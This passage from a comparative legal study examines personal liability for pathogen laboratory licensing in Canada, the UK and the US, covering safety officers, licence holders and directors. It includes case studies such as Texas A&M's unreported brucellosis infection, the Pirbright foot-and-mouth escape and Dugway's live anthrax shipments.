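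Under section 63, if an organisation commits an offence, its directors, officers and agents are guilty too if they "directed, authorized, assented to, acquiesced in or participated in" it. Prosecutors don't need to charge the organisation first. The list omits neglect, which the usual UK test includes. A Canadian director who carelessly failed to find out about a breach is therefore probably not liable under section 63, but one who knew and let it continue could be. The representative could easily count as an agent. It is less clear whether a BSO counts as an officer of the organisation, despite the job title.

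Under section 64, an offence by an employee acting within the scope of the job is also enough to prove an offence by the employer. The employer has a defence only if it shows that the employee acted without its knowledge or consent and that it exercised all due diligence to prevent the offence.

### A liable person or an expert?

A BSO of a tuberculosis laboratory who never inspected anything would breach section 36, which is an offence, and could in theory face a million-dollar fine and five years in prison. An American RO who neglected inspections would risk a civil fine but not prison, so Canada's maximum penalty is harsher on paper.

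The duty behind it is much narrower, though. An RO must "ensure" compliance, whereas a BSO must "promote and monitor" it and "assist" with manuals and investigations. If a student left a freezer unlocked, an RO would arguably be in breach, but the lapse by itself wouldn't show that a BSO had failed to monitor anything. A BSO who did fail can still plead due diligence, unlike an RO. The BSO is therefore an expert with a reporting duty, who is liable for neglecting the job but not for the laboratory's failures as such.

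Section 16 generally stops prosecutors from using an incident report against the licence holder or laboratory worker who made it, unless that person lied or was reckless. Oddly, it omits BSOs. A BSO who also works at the bench is presumably covered for reports made as a laboratory worker, but one who works only in the biosafety office may not be.

### A professor who refuses to hand over records

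A university biological safety officer auditing a laboratory that grows drug-resistant tuberculosis, a Risk Group 3 pathogen, might ask the professor in charge for the freezer inventory and staff training records. The professor might reply that the inventory would reveal unpublished work and that the biosafety office has no right to read it.

The professor does licensed work, so the BSO may require any records needed for the audit. An inventory and training records are plainly needed, though she could argue that some pages aren't. There is no exception for confidential records. If she still refuses, she is probably obstructing the BSO, which breaks a condition of the licence. The Act requires everyone working under the licence to obey its conditions. Since the pathogen is in Risk Group 3, the maximum penalty on indictment is a $1 million fine and five years in prison, although a prosecution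 over one refusal seems very unlikely.

The biological safety officer (BSO) can't search the researcher's office or close her laboratory. Once the researcher knows she is breaking the rules and hasn't corrected the problem, the BSO must inform the university in writing. The letter would normally go to the licence holder representative, here the vice-president for research. The BSO has no express duty to tell the Minister about the refusal.

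The university now has to act, for example by ordering the professor to produce the records or by stopping her access to the laboratory. If the vice-president instead files the letter away because the professor brings in large grants, the university can no longer claim that she acted without its knowledge, and it will struggle to prove due diligence. The vice-president may also have personally "acquiesced" in the offence.

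If the government hears of the dispute, it has stronger powers than the BSO. Under section 40.2, added in 2026, an inspector can order the professor herself to provide the documents. An inspector can also order her or the university to fix the breach, and the Minister can suspend the licence if the work breaks the law.

The BSO's legal position depends mostly on whether the BSO wrote the letter. A BSO who asked for the records, warned the professor and wrote to the university has done what the Regulations require, even if the inventory later turns out to be missing a vial. One who dropped the request to avoid an argument has failed to perform a duty, and since March 2026 has arguably failed to use a power as well. But writing the letter could damage the BSO's career. The Act has no section on dismissal or retaliation, and the ban on obstruction would probably protect the BSO only if the university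 punished the BSO in order to stop the audit.

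## Who answers for a UK pathogen licence?

The licence holder, nearly always an organisation, answers for a UK pathogen licence. No UK pathogen law requires a laboratory to appoint an equivalent of the American responsible official (RO) or the Canadian biological safety officer (BSO). Individuals are liable under more general rules, mainly those for careless employees and for directors who agreed to an organisation's offence or neglected to prevent it.

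Those rules are in several laws because the UK has no single pathogen licence. Only work with certain animal pathogens needs a licence in the strict sense. For human pathogens and genetically modified organisms, a laboratory notifies the government or asks for its consent under separate regulations, and a 2001 counter-terrorism Act adds security duties.

### Who can hold a licence

Three similar orders under the Animal Health Act 1981 set the rules for animal pathogens: *The Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008* for England, a Welsh order of the same year, and *The Specified Animal Pathogens (Scotland) Order 2009*. Northern Ireland has its own legislation. The orders forbid any "person" to possess a listed pathogen, such as foot-and-mouth virus, without a licence. In law a "person" can be an individual or an organisation, such as a company or university, so either can hold the licence. Neither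 the English nor the Scottish order sets any rank, qualification or residence test.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issues the licences and inspects the laboratories. According to HSE's guidance for licence holders, *The containment and control of specified animal pathogens* (2024), the holder will usually be the organisation where the work takes place and only rarely an individual. Someone "empowered to act on behalf of the organisation" must sign the application, but signing doesn't make that person the licence holder. There is no other test of seniority, so the signatory could presumably be a vice-chancellor or a laboratory manager with delegated authority.

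The government sorts animal pathogens into four groups by how dangerous they are and how easily they spread from a laboratory. Pathogens in Groups 2, 3 and 4 need a licence, which usually lasts five years. The applicant sends HSE a risk assessment and a description of its management arrangements, and HSE may inspect the site before granting the licence, especially for Groups 3 and 4. HSE assesses how the organisation will manage the work but doesn't approve a particular person to take charge of it.

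### What the licence requires

A standard licence has eleven conditions, all of which bind the licence holder. The first ten cover management, training, risk assessment, containment, operating procedures, waste, transport, emergencies, notification and cooperation with inspectors. The eleventh applies only to foot-and-mouth virus and requires the laboratory to meet a set of international standards.

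The conditions mostly set goals and leave the method to the laboratory. Some are strict. The holder must keep all equipment used with the pathogens "in efficient working order, and in good repair", and reasonable effort is not enough. The condition on staff behaviour is less strict, since the holder need only ensure "so far as is reasonably practicable" that people follow their training.

If a pathogen escapes, the holder must notify HSE immediately. HSE expects a telephone call, followed by a written report within 24 hours. The holder must also report a near miss, termed a "dangerous occurrence" in the licence, within 24 hours. The holder must tell HSE about changes in key personnel too, such as a new manager of the work or a new safety adviser, and explain why the person is suitable. This is a weak form of outside approval, because HSE could object by using its powers over the licence,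 but the holder doesn't need its consent to make the appointment.

An inspector who finds a breach can serve an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for fixing it. If the work may seriously harm animals, the inspector can serve a prohibition notice to stop it at once. The English order lets the inspector serve this notice on "that person" but doesn't mention a person beforehand. The Scottish order allows it to be served on "any person carrying on such activities", which could include an individual scientist. Recipients have 21 days to appeal. The government can also suspend or revoke the licence by written notice at any time. The orders don't provide the hearing or 31-day delay that most Canadian licence holders get.

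### The safety officer advises

Condition 1 requires the holder to appoint one or more "competent persons" to help it comply, unless this would be inappropriate. In most laboratories, one of them will be the biological safety officer. The holder must give them enough time and resources for the job, and HSE says they should have the training, experience and authority to do it.

Their job is still to advise, and HSE's guidance explicitly makes the organisation, not the adviser, responsible for preventing breaches. The adviser can be an outside consultant if the organisation has nobody suitable. In a small laboratory working with one Group 2 pathogen, the adviser can even be the lead scientist, as long as someone independent reviews the advice. A safety committee can also contribute, but it doesn't replace the competent person.

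The licence does not give the safety officer power to stop an experiment or a duty to tell HSE about a breach, but the officer must answer an inspector's questions. The orders prevent prosecutors from using those answers against the officer or the officer's spouse or civil partner, so officers can describe their own mistakes to an inspector fairly safely.

The officer also has some protection from the employer. The Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for carrying out health and safety work that the employer assigned, and it protects whistleblowers who report an offence to a regulator.

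British law does require named individuals for animal experiments. A site that conducts them needs a separate licence under the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, and that licence must name a vet and other people responsible for the animals' care. A laboratory that infects chickens with bird flu therefore has someone named as responsible for the chickens' welfare, but no one is named as responsible for containing the virus.

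### Human and genetically modified pathogens

The Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, which cover pathogens that can infect people, put the main duties on the employer. The employer must assess the risk to staff, control it and notify HSE before first using the more dangerous groups of pathogen. It must also, so far as is reasonably practicable, protect anyone else the work might affect. Employees have the narrower duties of using the safety measures properly and reporting any defect to the employer at once. An employer can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

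The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 put their duties on whoever undertakes the work, in practice the university or company. For modified microorganisms, it must assess the risks to human health and the environment and set up a safety committee to advise on the assessment. It must notify the authorities before first using the premises, and it needs their consent for the two most dangerous classes of work.

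These rules overlap with the animal orders because some animal pathogens also infect people, and a laboratory might modify any of them. According to HSE, a laboratory covered by two sets of rules must follow the stricter one wherever they differ.

Both sets of regulations rely on the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 for enforcement. Under the related Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, an employer cannot defend itself by blaming an employee or its appointed safety adviser, so it keeps its full duty whatever title it gives the safety officer.

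### The occupier's security duties

Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 deals with the theft and misuse of listed dangerous pathogens and toxins. The list has included some animal pathogens, such as foot-and-mouth virus, since 2007. The duties fall on the occupier of the premises, which is usually an organisation.

The occupier must notify the Home Secretary before keeping or using anything on the list. The police can then demand information about security, require the names of everyone with access, and direct the occupier to install better locks or alarms. The Home Secretary can order the occupier to dispose of a pathogen, or to deny a particular person access for reasons such as national security. The UK government therefore knows the name of everyone with access, as the US government does, but the Act doesn't require the occupier to put one of them in charge.

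### How liability reaches individuals

The table shows who has the main duty under each law and how an individual can become liable.

| Law | Who has the main duty | How an individual can be liable | Maximum penalty for an individual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specified animal pathogens orders | Licence holder | As the licence holder, or as an accomplice | Six months in prison, a fine, or both |
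| 1974 Act and the regulations that rely on it | Employer, or whoever undertakes the work | As a senior officer (section 37) or an employee (section 7) | Two years, an unlimited fine, or both |
| Part 7 of the 2001 Act | Occupier | As a senior officer (section 68) | Five years, an unlimited fine, or both |

The animal orders have the lightest penalties. *Penalties and time limits* (2006), a section of the Animal Health and Welfare (Scotland) Act 2006, gives the Scottish maximum as six months in prison or a fine at "level 5 on the standard scale". England and Wales use the same formula, but a level 5 fine is £5,000 in Scotland and has had no upper limit in England and Wales since 2015. A court can't imprison a university, so a Scottish university that broke a licence condition would face a fine of a few thousand pounds, far less than it would lose if its licence were taken away.

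The English and Scottish orders also have no clause that extends an organisation's offence to its directors. Each order provides only that a person must not break a condition imposed on that person, and the conditions bind only the licence holder. A prosecutor would therefore have to treat a director as an accomplice and prove that the director knew the essential facts and intentionally helped or encouraged the breach.

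Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, when a company or other corporate body commits a health and safety offence, a director, manager, secretary or "similar officer" is also guilty if they consented to it or connived in it, or if it was attributable to their neglect. Unlike consent and connivance, neglect doesn't require knowledge of the breach. In 2007 the Court of Appeal held that an officer can be guilty of neglect if the circumstances should have prompted them to ask questions. Section 68 of the 2001 Act applies the same test to security offences.

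Courts have interpreted "manager" fairly narrowly. In 1992 the Court of Appeal quashed the fire safety convictions of an assistant manager at Foyles, the London bookshop, who had been in charge while his boss was on holiday. He had been convicted under a clause with similar wording, which the court said was aimed at people with real authority over the organisation's policy. On that reasoning, most biological safety officers fall outside section 37, because they advise the people who decide.

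A written safety role can expose someone more senior to criminal liability. In *Armour v Skeen* (1977), a Scottish court upheld the conviction of Strathclyde Regional Council's director of roads after a workman fell to his death from a bridge. The council had given him the duty of drawing up a safety policy for his department, and his failure to do so was the neglect that made him liable. An organisation that gives a named executive responsibility for containment may therefore make that executive easier to convict, even though no pathogen law requires the appointment.

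Section 7 applies to every employee, from a laboratory technician to a salaried chief executive. Employees must take reasonable care for their own safety and that of anyone their acts or omissions at work may affect, and they must cooperate with their employer on safety. The prosecutor must prove that the employee breached one of these duties. An outside consultant isn't an employee, but can be prosecuted under section 36 if their act or default caused someone else's offence.

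If a person is convicted of a serious offence connected with managing a company, the court can also disqualify them from acting as a company director for up to 15 years. If someone dies, prosecutors in England and Wales can charge an individual with gross negligence manslaughter, which carries a maximum sentence of life.

The 1974 Act's duties bind the Crown, including its laboratories, but the Act's criminal penalties do not, so a court can't convict a ministry or an agency that is part of one. Crown employees can still be prosecuted as individuals. If the Animal and Plant Health Agency, which is part of the environment department, exposed its staff to a virus, HSE could formally censure the agency, but a court could convict only individual employees.

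### A leaking drain

Suppose a vaccine company rents a high-containment laboratory from a university. The company works with an unmodified strain of bird flu that can infect people. Wastewater from the laboratory runs through an underground drain to a treatment plant, which kills the virus. Under the lease, the university must repair the drain.

In March the company's safety officer finds a cracked joint under the car park. She emails the company's site director and the university's head of estates and recommends stopping work until someone repairs it. The two of them argue about the bill, and the laboratory stays open. In June an HSE inspector finds the leak.

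| Who | Possible charge | What the prosecutor must prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Breaking its licence conditions | The company failed to do what a condition required |
| Company | Putting staff or others at risk (1974 Act, sections 2 and 3) | Its work exposed people to a risk |
| University | Failing to make premises safe (section 4) | It controlled the drain, and the drain put people working there at risk |
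| Site director | Consent, connivance or neglect (section 37) | The company committed an offence, the director was senior enough, and the offence was due to one of the three |
| Safety officer | Lack of reasonable care (section 7) | She did less than a reasonable employee would have done |

The licence offence is the easiest to prove. The crack shows that the company didn't keep its equipment in good repair. The lease is no defence, because the licence also requires the company to make effective arrangements with anyone who shares the premises. The company probably also broke its duty to notify. HSE lists improperly treated waste in a sewer as an example of an escape, and the failure of a neglected valve in waste pipework as a dangerous occurrence. A leak of untreated waste into the soil seems at least as serious, so the company should have telephoned in March.

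The charges under the 1974 Act do not require anyone to have caught bird flu. The Science Museum in London lost an appeal on this point in 1993, after HSE inspectors found that its cooling system could spread the bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease. The Court of Appeal held that exposing the public to a possible danger was enough. Once the prosecutor has proved the risk, the company and the university each have to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. That would be difficult here because they could have closed the laboratory.

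The university doesn't hold the licence, so it can't break the licence conditions. The lease makes it liable, because section 4 treats anyone with a contractual duty to repair premises as having control over the matters that the duty covers. An inspector could also order the university to disinfect the car park at its own expense.

The email is the best evidence against the site director, who knew about the crack and kept the laboratory open. That looks like consent or connivance, and is certainly hard to distinguish from neglect. The main argument would be over whether the director is senior enough to be charged. A director who sets the site's budget and policy probably is, while a building manager who reports to someone else may not be. The head of estates could face the same charge if the university is guilty.

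The safety officer has probably done enough. She found the fault, reported it to the people who could fix it and recommended stopping work. She had no power to close the laboratory and no duty to ring HSE. Her position would be much worse if she had noticed the crack and told nobody, or signed a form stating that the drain was sound. An American RO in her place would have had to ensure that the laboratory complied, so would be much more exposed after sending the same email.

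The case changes if the drain carries unmodified foot-and-mouth virus, which hardly ever infects people. The 1974 Act offences in the table all depend on a risk to people, so the cases against the university and the safety officer would mostly fail. The company would still be liable under its licence, but the site director could be charged only as an accomplice. Personal liability is therefore weakest for the unmodified virus, even though it could devastate British farming. It would be much stronger if the virus were genetically modified, because the 2014 regulations would then apply, and section 37 with them.

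### Reform

This patchwork remains despite an attempt to replace it. After the 2007 foot-and-mouth outbreak, Sir Bill Callaghan reviewed the rules on the government's behalf. According to HSE's *Background on the regulation of specified animal pathogens*, ministers accepted two of his main recommendations: HSE should become the single regulator for human and animal pathogens, and a single legal framework should cover both, along with genetically modified organisms.

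The first happened in stages, with HSE taking over inspection and enforcement in 2008 and licensing in April 2015. The second has not happened, as the three orders were still the main legislation on animal pathogens when HSE updated its licensing page, *Specified Animal Pathogens and SAPO Licensing Requirements*, on 19 May 2026. The page doesn't add a named official to the requirements for a licence. Pathogen regulation also hasn't adopted anything like the Senior Managers Regime, which requires UK banks to assign particular responsibilities to particular executives.

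The Crime and Policing Bill, which came before Parliament in February 2025, proposed making an organisation guilty of any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within their actual or apparent authority. This works in the opposite direction to section 37, which makes an officer liable for the organisation's offence. For pathogen laboratories, the change would matter most for offences that require proof of a guilty mind, such as knowingly giving the police false information about security. Prosecutors can already show that a company broke its licence conditions without it.

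## When licensed laboratories failed, who was held to account?

Regulators and courts have mostly penalised organisations for laboratory failures. Individuals have lost jobs, security clearances and careers, but usually because their employers acted. The conduct of a Responsible Official (RO) is prominent in only one of the five cases below, that of Texas A&M University, where the university bore the penalty.

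### Texas A&M's unreported infection

On 9 February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M helped colleagues with an experiment that sprayed Brucella bacteria, a select agent, into a chamber of test animals. She knew the chamber from her own work on tuberculosis and cleaned it afterwards as she would have for tuberculosis. She caught brucellosis, which begins like flu and can damage the heart or nervous system. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that she had not been trained or authorised to work with Brucella.

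Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a routine visit 13 days later and noticed nothing. They could hardly have known about the infection, because she wasn't ill yet. But the university hadn't told them that it was spraying Brucella, so according to GAO they had no reason to check the training or risk assessments for that work. The health department's inspector general later alleged that the RO had failed to obtain approval for such experiments. If so, the RO's omission weakened the inspection.

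Eddie Davis, the university's interim president, testified in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Germs, Viruses, and Secrets* (2008) that when the researcher reported her illness that April, the head of the laboratory had his staff tested and told the university's biological safety officer (BSO) the same day. Davis said that the failure to then report the illness to CDC occurred with the BSO. The county health department entered the diagnosis in a public health database that passed it to CDC automatically, but evidently this didn't alert the select agent inspectors.

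At the time, the university's responsible official and biosafety officer were different people, and Davis's written testimony leaves open whether the biosafety officer told the responsible official about the infection. Bart Stupak, who chaired the hearing, said the biosafety officer was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training who had taken on the job as an extra duty. Davis didn't know who had appointed the officer. He also said the university's compliance office did not fully understand what the laboratories were doing.

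The university decided to merge the two posts and have the new official report directly to senior management. Davis wanted an accomplished scientist with experience of biological compliance. Seniority alone might not have helped in 2006, because a vice president who never heard about the infection couldn't have reported it. The new official would hear about infections and have the standing to call CDC, but would have no counterpart to notice their mistakes.

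CDC learned of the infection because the Sunshine Project, a small Texas group that monitored biodefence laboratories, asked the university for incident records under the state's open records law in October 2006. The university produced one document in November, found more in April 2007 and then told CDC, about a year after the diagnosis. That month it also reported that three other workers had raised levels of antibodies to the bacterium that causes Q fever. Davis said the university had found those results itself and reported them out of caution, but GAO wrote that CDC's inspectors had come across them.

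CDC halted Brucella work at Texas A&M on 20 April and all select agent work there on 30 June, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). An 18-member team then spent five days on site. Its findings included missing samples, unapproved experiments and workers without FBI clearance. Texas A&M's vice president for research and its safety manager resigned, according to *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. Members of Congress spoke of dismissals.

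In 2008 Texas A&M paid $1 million. The inspector general's archived list of settlements mentions the responsible official in four of the allegations: failing to apply to amend the registration, failing to get approval for the spraying experiments, failing to know the rules and ensure compliance, and failing to see that faults found in annual inspections were corrected. The university denied all liability. According to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, its new president, Elsa Murano, had proposed the sum so that research could resume sooner. The laboratories had been shut for almost eight months by then, and the university presumably thought further delay would cost more than the fine.

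### Foot-and-mouth virus at Pirbright

In the summer of 2007 foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in Surrey and infected cattle on nearby farms. The government-funded Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine company, Merial, both worked there. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traced the outbreak to the site but couldn't tell which laboratory was the source. It also criticised poor communication between the two organisations, according to eFeedLink's *UK health agency says Pirbright facility at heart of FMD outbreak* (2007).

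Surrey County Council considered prosecuting the laboratories for breaking their licence conditions after an official report concluded that the foot-and-mouth virus had escaped through a faulty drainage pipe and infected eight farms, at a cost of millions of pounds. Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak* reports that the council dropped the case because it could not prove whose virus it was. Peter Denard, the council's trading standards manager, blamed the shared facilities. In Country Life's *Foot & Mouth*, he called on the government to ensure that one laboratory is held accountable in such circumstances.

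Britain had no named official to blame, and it isn't obvious that having one would have changed the result. If each laboratory had appointed an RO, each RO could have blamed the other laboratory. Denard wanted a single body answerable for a shared site, which differs from having a named person in every organisation. The government responded mainly with engineering and inspection measures. The measures reported in The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007) required both laboratories to sterilise all waste inside the high-containment area and follow improvement plans.

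Seven years later, HSE did prosecute the institute, by then called the Pirbright Institute, over two incidents during experiments on infected cattle in November 2012 and January 2013. No virus escaped. The institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches of its licence and had to pay a £22,350 fine and £50,000 in costs, according to MRCVSonline's *Institute fined £22k for foot-and-mouth failings*. The fine averaged about £2,800 a breach, against a maximum of £5,000. *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures* (2014), from the prosecutor's chambers, 6 Pump Court, describes the case as the first under the 2008 order.

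The Pirbright Institute said it had reported the breaches as soon as it became aware of them. HSE therefore prosecuted a laboratory that had reported itself and released nothing, while nobody was prosecuted for the outbreak that infected eight farms. The outcomes differed because of the evidence, since only one organisation could have been responsible in the later case. Even so, the precedent could make it harder for a safety officer to persuade a director to report a breach to the regulator.

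### Live anthrax from Dugway

On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a US Army shipment that should have contained only dead ones. The Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) traces the live spores to Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016) reports that the Army eventually found Dugway had sent live anthrax to 194 facilities, in all 50 states and nine other countries, over more than a decade.

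Paul Ostrowski, the general who led the investigation, told reporters that "no single individual" was directly responsible, but his 157-page report singled out William King, who commanded Dugway as a colonel from July 2009 to July 2011 and was promoted to brigadier general after leaving. When shipping errors came to light in those years, King "downplayed" them in reports to his superiors, according to *Army Blames 'Complacent' Leadership at Dugway for Anthrax Scandal* (2016). The investigators also wrote that he "repeatedly deflected blame", as quoted in Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016).

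King and 11 others faced possible punishment. The Army later reprimanded him for failing to respond properly to safety lapses. A defence official quoted in Army Times' *Army reprimands general over anthrax debacle* said the reprimand effectively ended his career. He had left the post about five years earlier, and had held it for only two of the years in which Dugway shipped live spores.

The Army therefore disciplined a commander, whose post is separate from that of the responsible official (RO). That seems right if the main fault was that bad news reached the top and went no further. An RO under such a commander is in a difficult position, because the commander controls the RO's budget and career. The RO's strongest protection is the duty to report directly to the government, a duty that the 2017 rules extended to inactivation failures like Dugway's.

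The Army's investigators blamed individuals but also found technical failures. The method used to kill spores was unreliable, and a stricter commander would not have made it more effective. The investigators made 35 recommendations, and GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found that the Defense Department had made progress on them.

### The warning at Winnipeg

The National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg belongs to the Public Health Agency of Canada, which also administers the country's pathogen law. In August 2018, Canada's intelligence service warned senior health officials about possible "insider threat activities" linked to two of the laboratory's scientists, Xiangguo Qiu and her husband, Keding Cheng. The officials did not immediately restrict the couple's access to sensitive material. Seven months later, the laboratory shipped live Ebola and Henipah viruses to the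 Wuhan Institute of Virology. *Foreign Interference* (Cooper, 2024) draws this account from a parliamentary committee report, *The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada* (Canadian House of Commons, 2024).

The government later revoked both scientists' security clearances and dismissed them. This case concerned loyalty and security, unlike the others, and nobody caught a disease. A biological safety officer (BSO) could have done little about it. Researchers must tell their BSO before exporting a pathogen, so the BSO presumably knew, or should have known, about the shipment. But the intelligence service had given its warning to senior officials. As at Texas A&M, the relevant facts were in different offices, and naming one official would have brought those facts together only if the other offices had to tell that official what they knew.

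In 2021 the House of Commons formally reprimanded the health agency's president, but for withholding documents about the affair rather than for the affair itself. The Scientist's *Canadian Official Reprimanded for Withholding Winnipeg Lab Info* cites a CBC report that no one outside Parliament had received such a rebuke since 1913. The health minister tabled redacted documents on 28 February 2024, nearly five years after the shipment.

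Because the regulator owned the laboratory, it could not easily fine itself, and suspending the licence would have closed its own facility. The United States has a similar problem because CDC, a regulator, has its own high-containment laboratories. GAO examined power failures in 2007 and 2008 at those laboratories. In such cases an outside body, such as a parliamentary committee or an audit office, may be the only one able to ask who knew what.

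### The closure at Fort Detrick

On 29 April 2025 the US health department halted work at the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where government scientists studied diseases such as Ebola. Reports at the time alleged safety violations, personnel misconduct and a possible Ebola exposure, according to *Elfreth Joins Maryland Delegation Demanding Answers*, from the Office of Congresswoman Elfreth. A National Institutes of Health spokesman blamed "personnel issues involving contract staff" in a statement to Wired, quoted in Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab*.

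The department put the director on leave, and an unnamed official said one worker had lost their job. The public has had little evidence for judging either decision. In June 2025 Maryland's members of Congress asked for a timeline of events and the status of an FBI investigation, according to Baltimore Fishbowl (2025). Some of them were still asking about the laboratory's status the following March, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Chris Van Hollen (2026). By then the government had restructured the facility. The closure appeared to have stopped its work for months, according to the senator's office.

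Gizmodo suggested some scepticism about the official explanation, because the department was going through a chaotic reorganisation at the time. The reorganisation doesn't show that the explanation was false. But the department owned the laboratory, employed its director and chose what to publish about the incident. An employer with that much control can quickly and easily put a named person on leave, and outsiders can't tell whether that person was at fault.

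The regulator's involvement was clearer in 2019 at another laboratory on the same base, the Army's infectious disease institute. The Scientist's *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research* describes how CDC found biosafety lapses there and research on dangerous pathogens stopped. CDC was separate from the Army, which owned the laboratory.

### Who paid the fines

Texas A&M's payment is the largest of ten select agent settlements that the US health department's inspector general published between 2008 and 2022. The first six are from an archived list and the last four from separate notices. The office may have reached other settlements in those years.

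| Date | Who paid | Amount | Main allegation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2008 | Texas A&M University | $1,000,000 | Many, including unreported exposures |
| March 2009 | Missouri company | $110,000 | Three unauthorised transfers |
| October 2009 | Wisconsin university | $40,000 | Restricted experiments without approval |
| May 2010 | South Dakota laboratory | $40,000 | Unapproved access and an unsecured freezer |
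| June 2011 | California entity | $50,000 | Possession of a toxin without registration |
| December 2011 | Alabama non-profit organisation | $25,000 | Unauthorised import |
| August 2017 | Michigan laboratory | $55,000 | Access for a restricted person |
| August 2017 | Utah laboratory | $250,000 | Access for a restricted person |
| June 2018 | Florida company | $100,000 | Transfer of a toxin to an unregistered recipient |
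| December 2022 | Wisconsin laboratory | $30,000 | Access for two people without current approval |

All ten payers were organisations. They paid $1.7 million in total, more than half of it from Texas A&M. The university announced its settlement in February 2008, although the list gives a date in August.

Some of these violations must have involved an identifiable person. The Missouri company, for example, allegedly sent CDC documents stating that two transfers had not yet happened when it already had the agents. Somebody prepared those documents, but the company paid the settlement. HHS OIG's *Michigan Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) and *Utah Laboratory Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2017) each concern access for someone who had no approval and later turned out to be a restricted person. The inspector general could in theory have pursued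 whoever allowed that access.

There are ordinary reasons to penalise the organisation rather than an individual. An organisation can pay more, and it can settle without anyone proving which employee was careless. Employers can also discipline staff themselves. But in the settlements on the archived list, each party denied liability and no judge or hearing officer made a finding. These cases therefore don't establish whether a responsible official who must "ensure compliance" is personally liable whenever the laboratory breaks a rule.

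HHS OIG's later notices, *Florida Company Settles Case Involving Select Agent Regulations* (2018) and *Wisconsin Laboratory Agrees to Pay $30,000* (2022), follow the same pattern. For most laboratories, losing permission to work is probably a bigger threat than fines of this size, though the government seldom withdrew permission between 2003 and 2016.

### Do named officials make laboratories safer?

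American data don't allow the obvious test, which is to compare accident rates in laboratories with and without an RO. Laboratories without an RO work only with pathogens outside the select agent rules, so they don't have to report accidents to the Federal Select Agent Program.

Changes in reporting are weaker evidence. Stupak told the 2007 hearing that CDC had received more than 100 incident reports in four years, over a third of them from the first nine months of 2007. The number of laboratories grew far too slowly to explain the jump. GAO counted 1,086 CDC-registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level in 2006 and 1,176 in 2007, an increase of about 8 per cent.

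One plausible explanation is that laboratories reported more after seeing what happened to Texas A&M. If so, enforcement and publicity made the ROs' reporting duty more effective. The existence of ROs can't explain the change, because they had been in place throughout those four years. The figures don't rule out the possibility that laboratories simply had more accidents in 2007.

Research on why people don't report accidents suggests that a named official could help or hinder reporting. GAO listed several barriers, including layers of management between workers and the safety office, fear of punishment, embarrassment and poor training. An accessible RO removes some of those layers. But an RO who expects a personal fine has a reason to decide that an ambiguous event wasn't an exposure.

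Several participants in the 2007 hearing wanted less punishment for mistakes. Davis supported "no fault reporting", and Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher, recommended a system like aviation's, in which people report errors so that others can learn from them. GAO's experts agreed that some anonymity would encourage reporting but weren't sure how it would work in laboratories, where people may not know that an exposure has happened. Gronvall and Davis had reason to worry about punishment, but Texas A&M's infection probably wouldn't have become public without outside pressure.

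Even an official who wants to comply needs a clear rule. After 2007, Texas A&M decided that raised antibodies counted as an exposure only if the worker had symptoms, and it stopped reporting cases without symptoms. CDC said that this would break the regulation, and it published guidance on such cases in January 2008. Until then, an RO acting in good faith could have reached either conclusion.

There is also little evidence that vetting individuals prevents deliberate misuse. A US government advisory board found few signs that programmes assessing scientists' reliability could identify dangerous ones. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist who the FBI alleged was solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, passed a lie detector test and kept his security clearance for years after the attacks. He died in 2008 without a trial. The check on an RO is mainly a search of official records, so it would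 be even less likely to reveal a hidden motive.

Workload also limits what one person can do. Davis said that Texas A&M's new registration document had reached 900 pages and was still growing, for four laboratories that would all have fitted inside the hearing room. An official with another full-time job could not keep track of that much paperwork and also notice what people were doing at the bench. The programme's advice against giving ROs other duties therefore seems sensible, but it is not binding.

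All this evidence is seriously biased. If an RO notices a failing steriliser and has it repaired, no accident happens and nobody writes a report. The famous cases are all failures, so they may make named officials look less useful than they are. Unreported accidents have the opposite effect, because a laboratory that conceals them looks safe. Experts told GAO that many incidents very probably go unreported. Nobody can calculate how much safety an RO adds without knowing how many accidents were prevented and how many went unreported.

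### The three countries compared

The table compares each country's rules with what happened in these cases for each of the five features of a named role. The British rows describe the licence holder and its safety adviser.

| Feature | Country | Law on paper | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside approval | United States | The FBI checks the RO and the federal programme approves them | Inspectors recorded no breach in the ten months to May 2020 |
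| | Canada | The government does not separately approve the BSO | At Winnipeg, the doubts concerned two scientists, and officials were slow to restrict their access |
| | United Kingdom | The licence holder tells HSE about a new adviser but needs no consent | Neither Pirbright case turned on an adviser's suitability |
| Authority to act | United States | The RO must have authority to act for the laboratory | Texas A&M's compliance office did not fully understand what its laboratories were doing |
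| | Canada | The BSO can demand records, and nobody may obstruct the BSO | Senior officials received the Winnipeg warning, and a BSO had no power over their response |
| | United Kingdom | The safety adviser only advises | Two organisations at Pirbright shared facilities and communicated poorly |
| Duty to report | United States | The laboratory must report releases immediately, and the RO must make several other reports | Texas A&M reported an infection about a year late |
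| | Canada | The licence holder reports incidents, and the BSO reports some problems directly | The Winnipeg warning came from the intelligence service |
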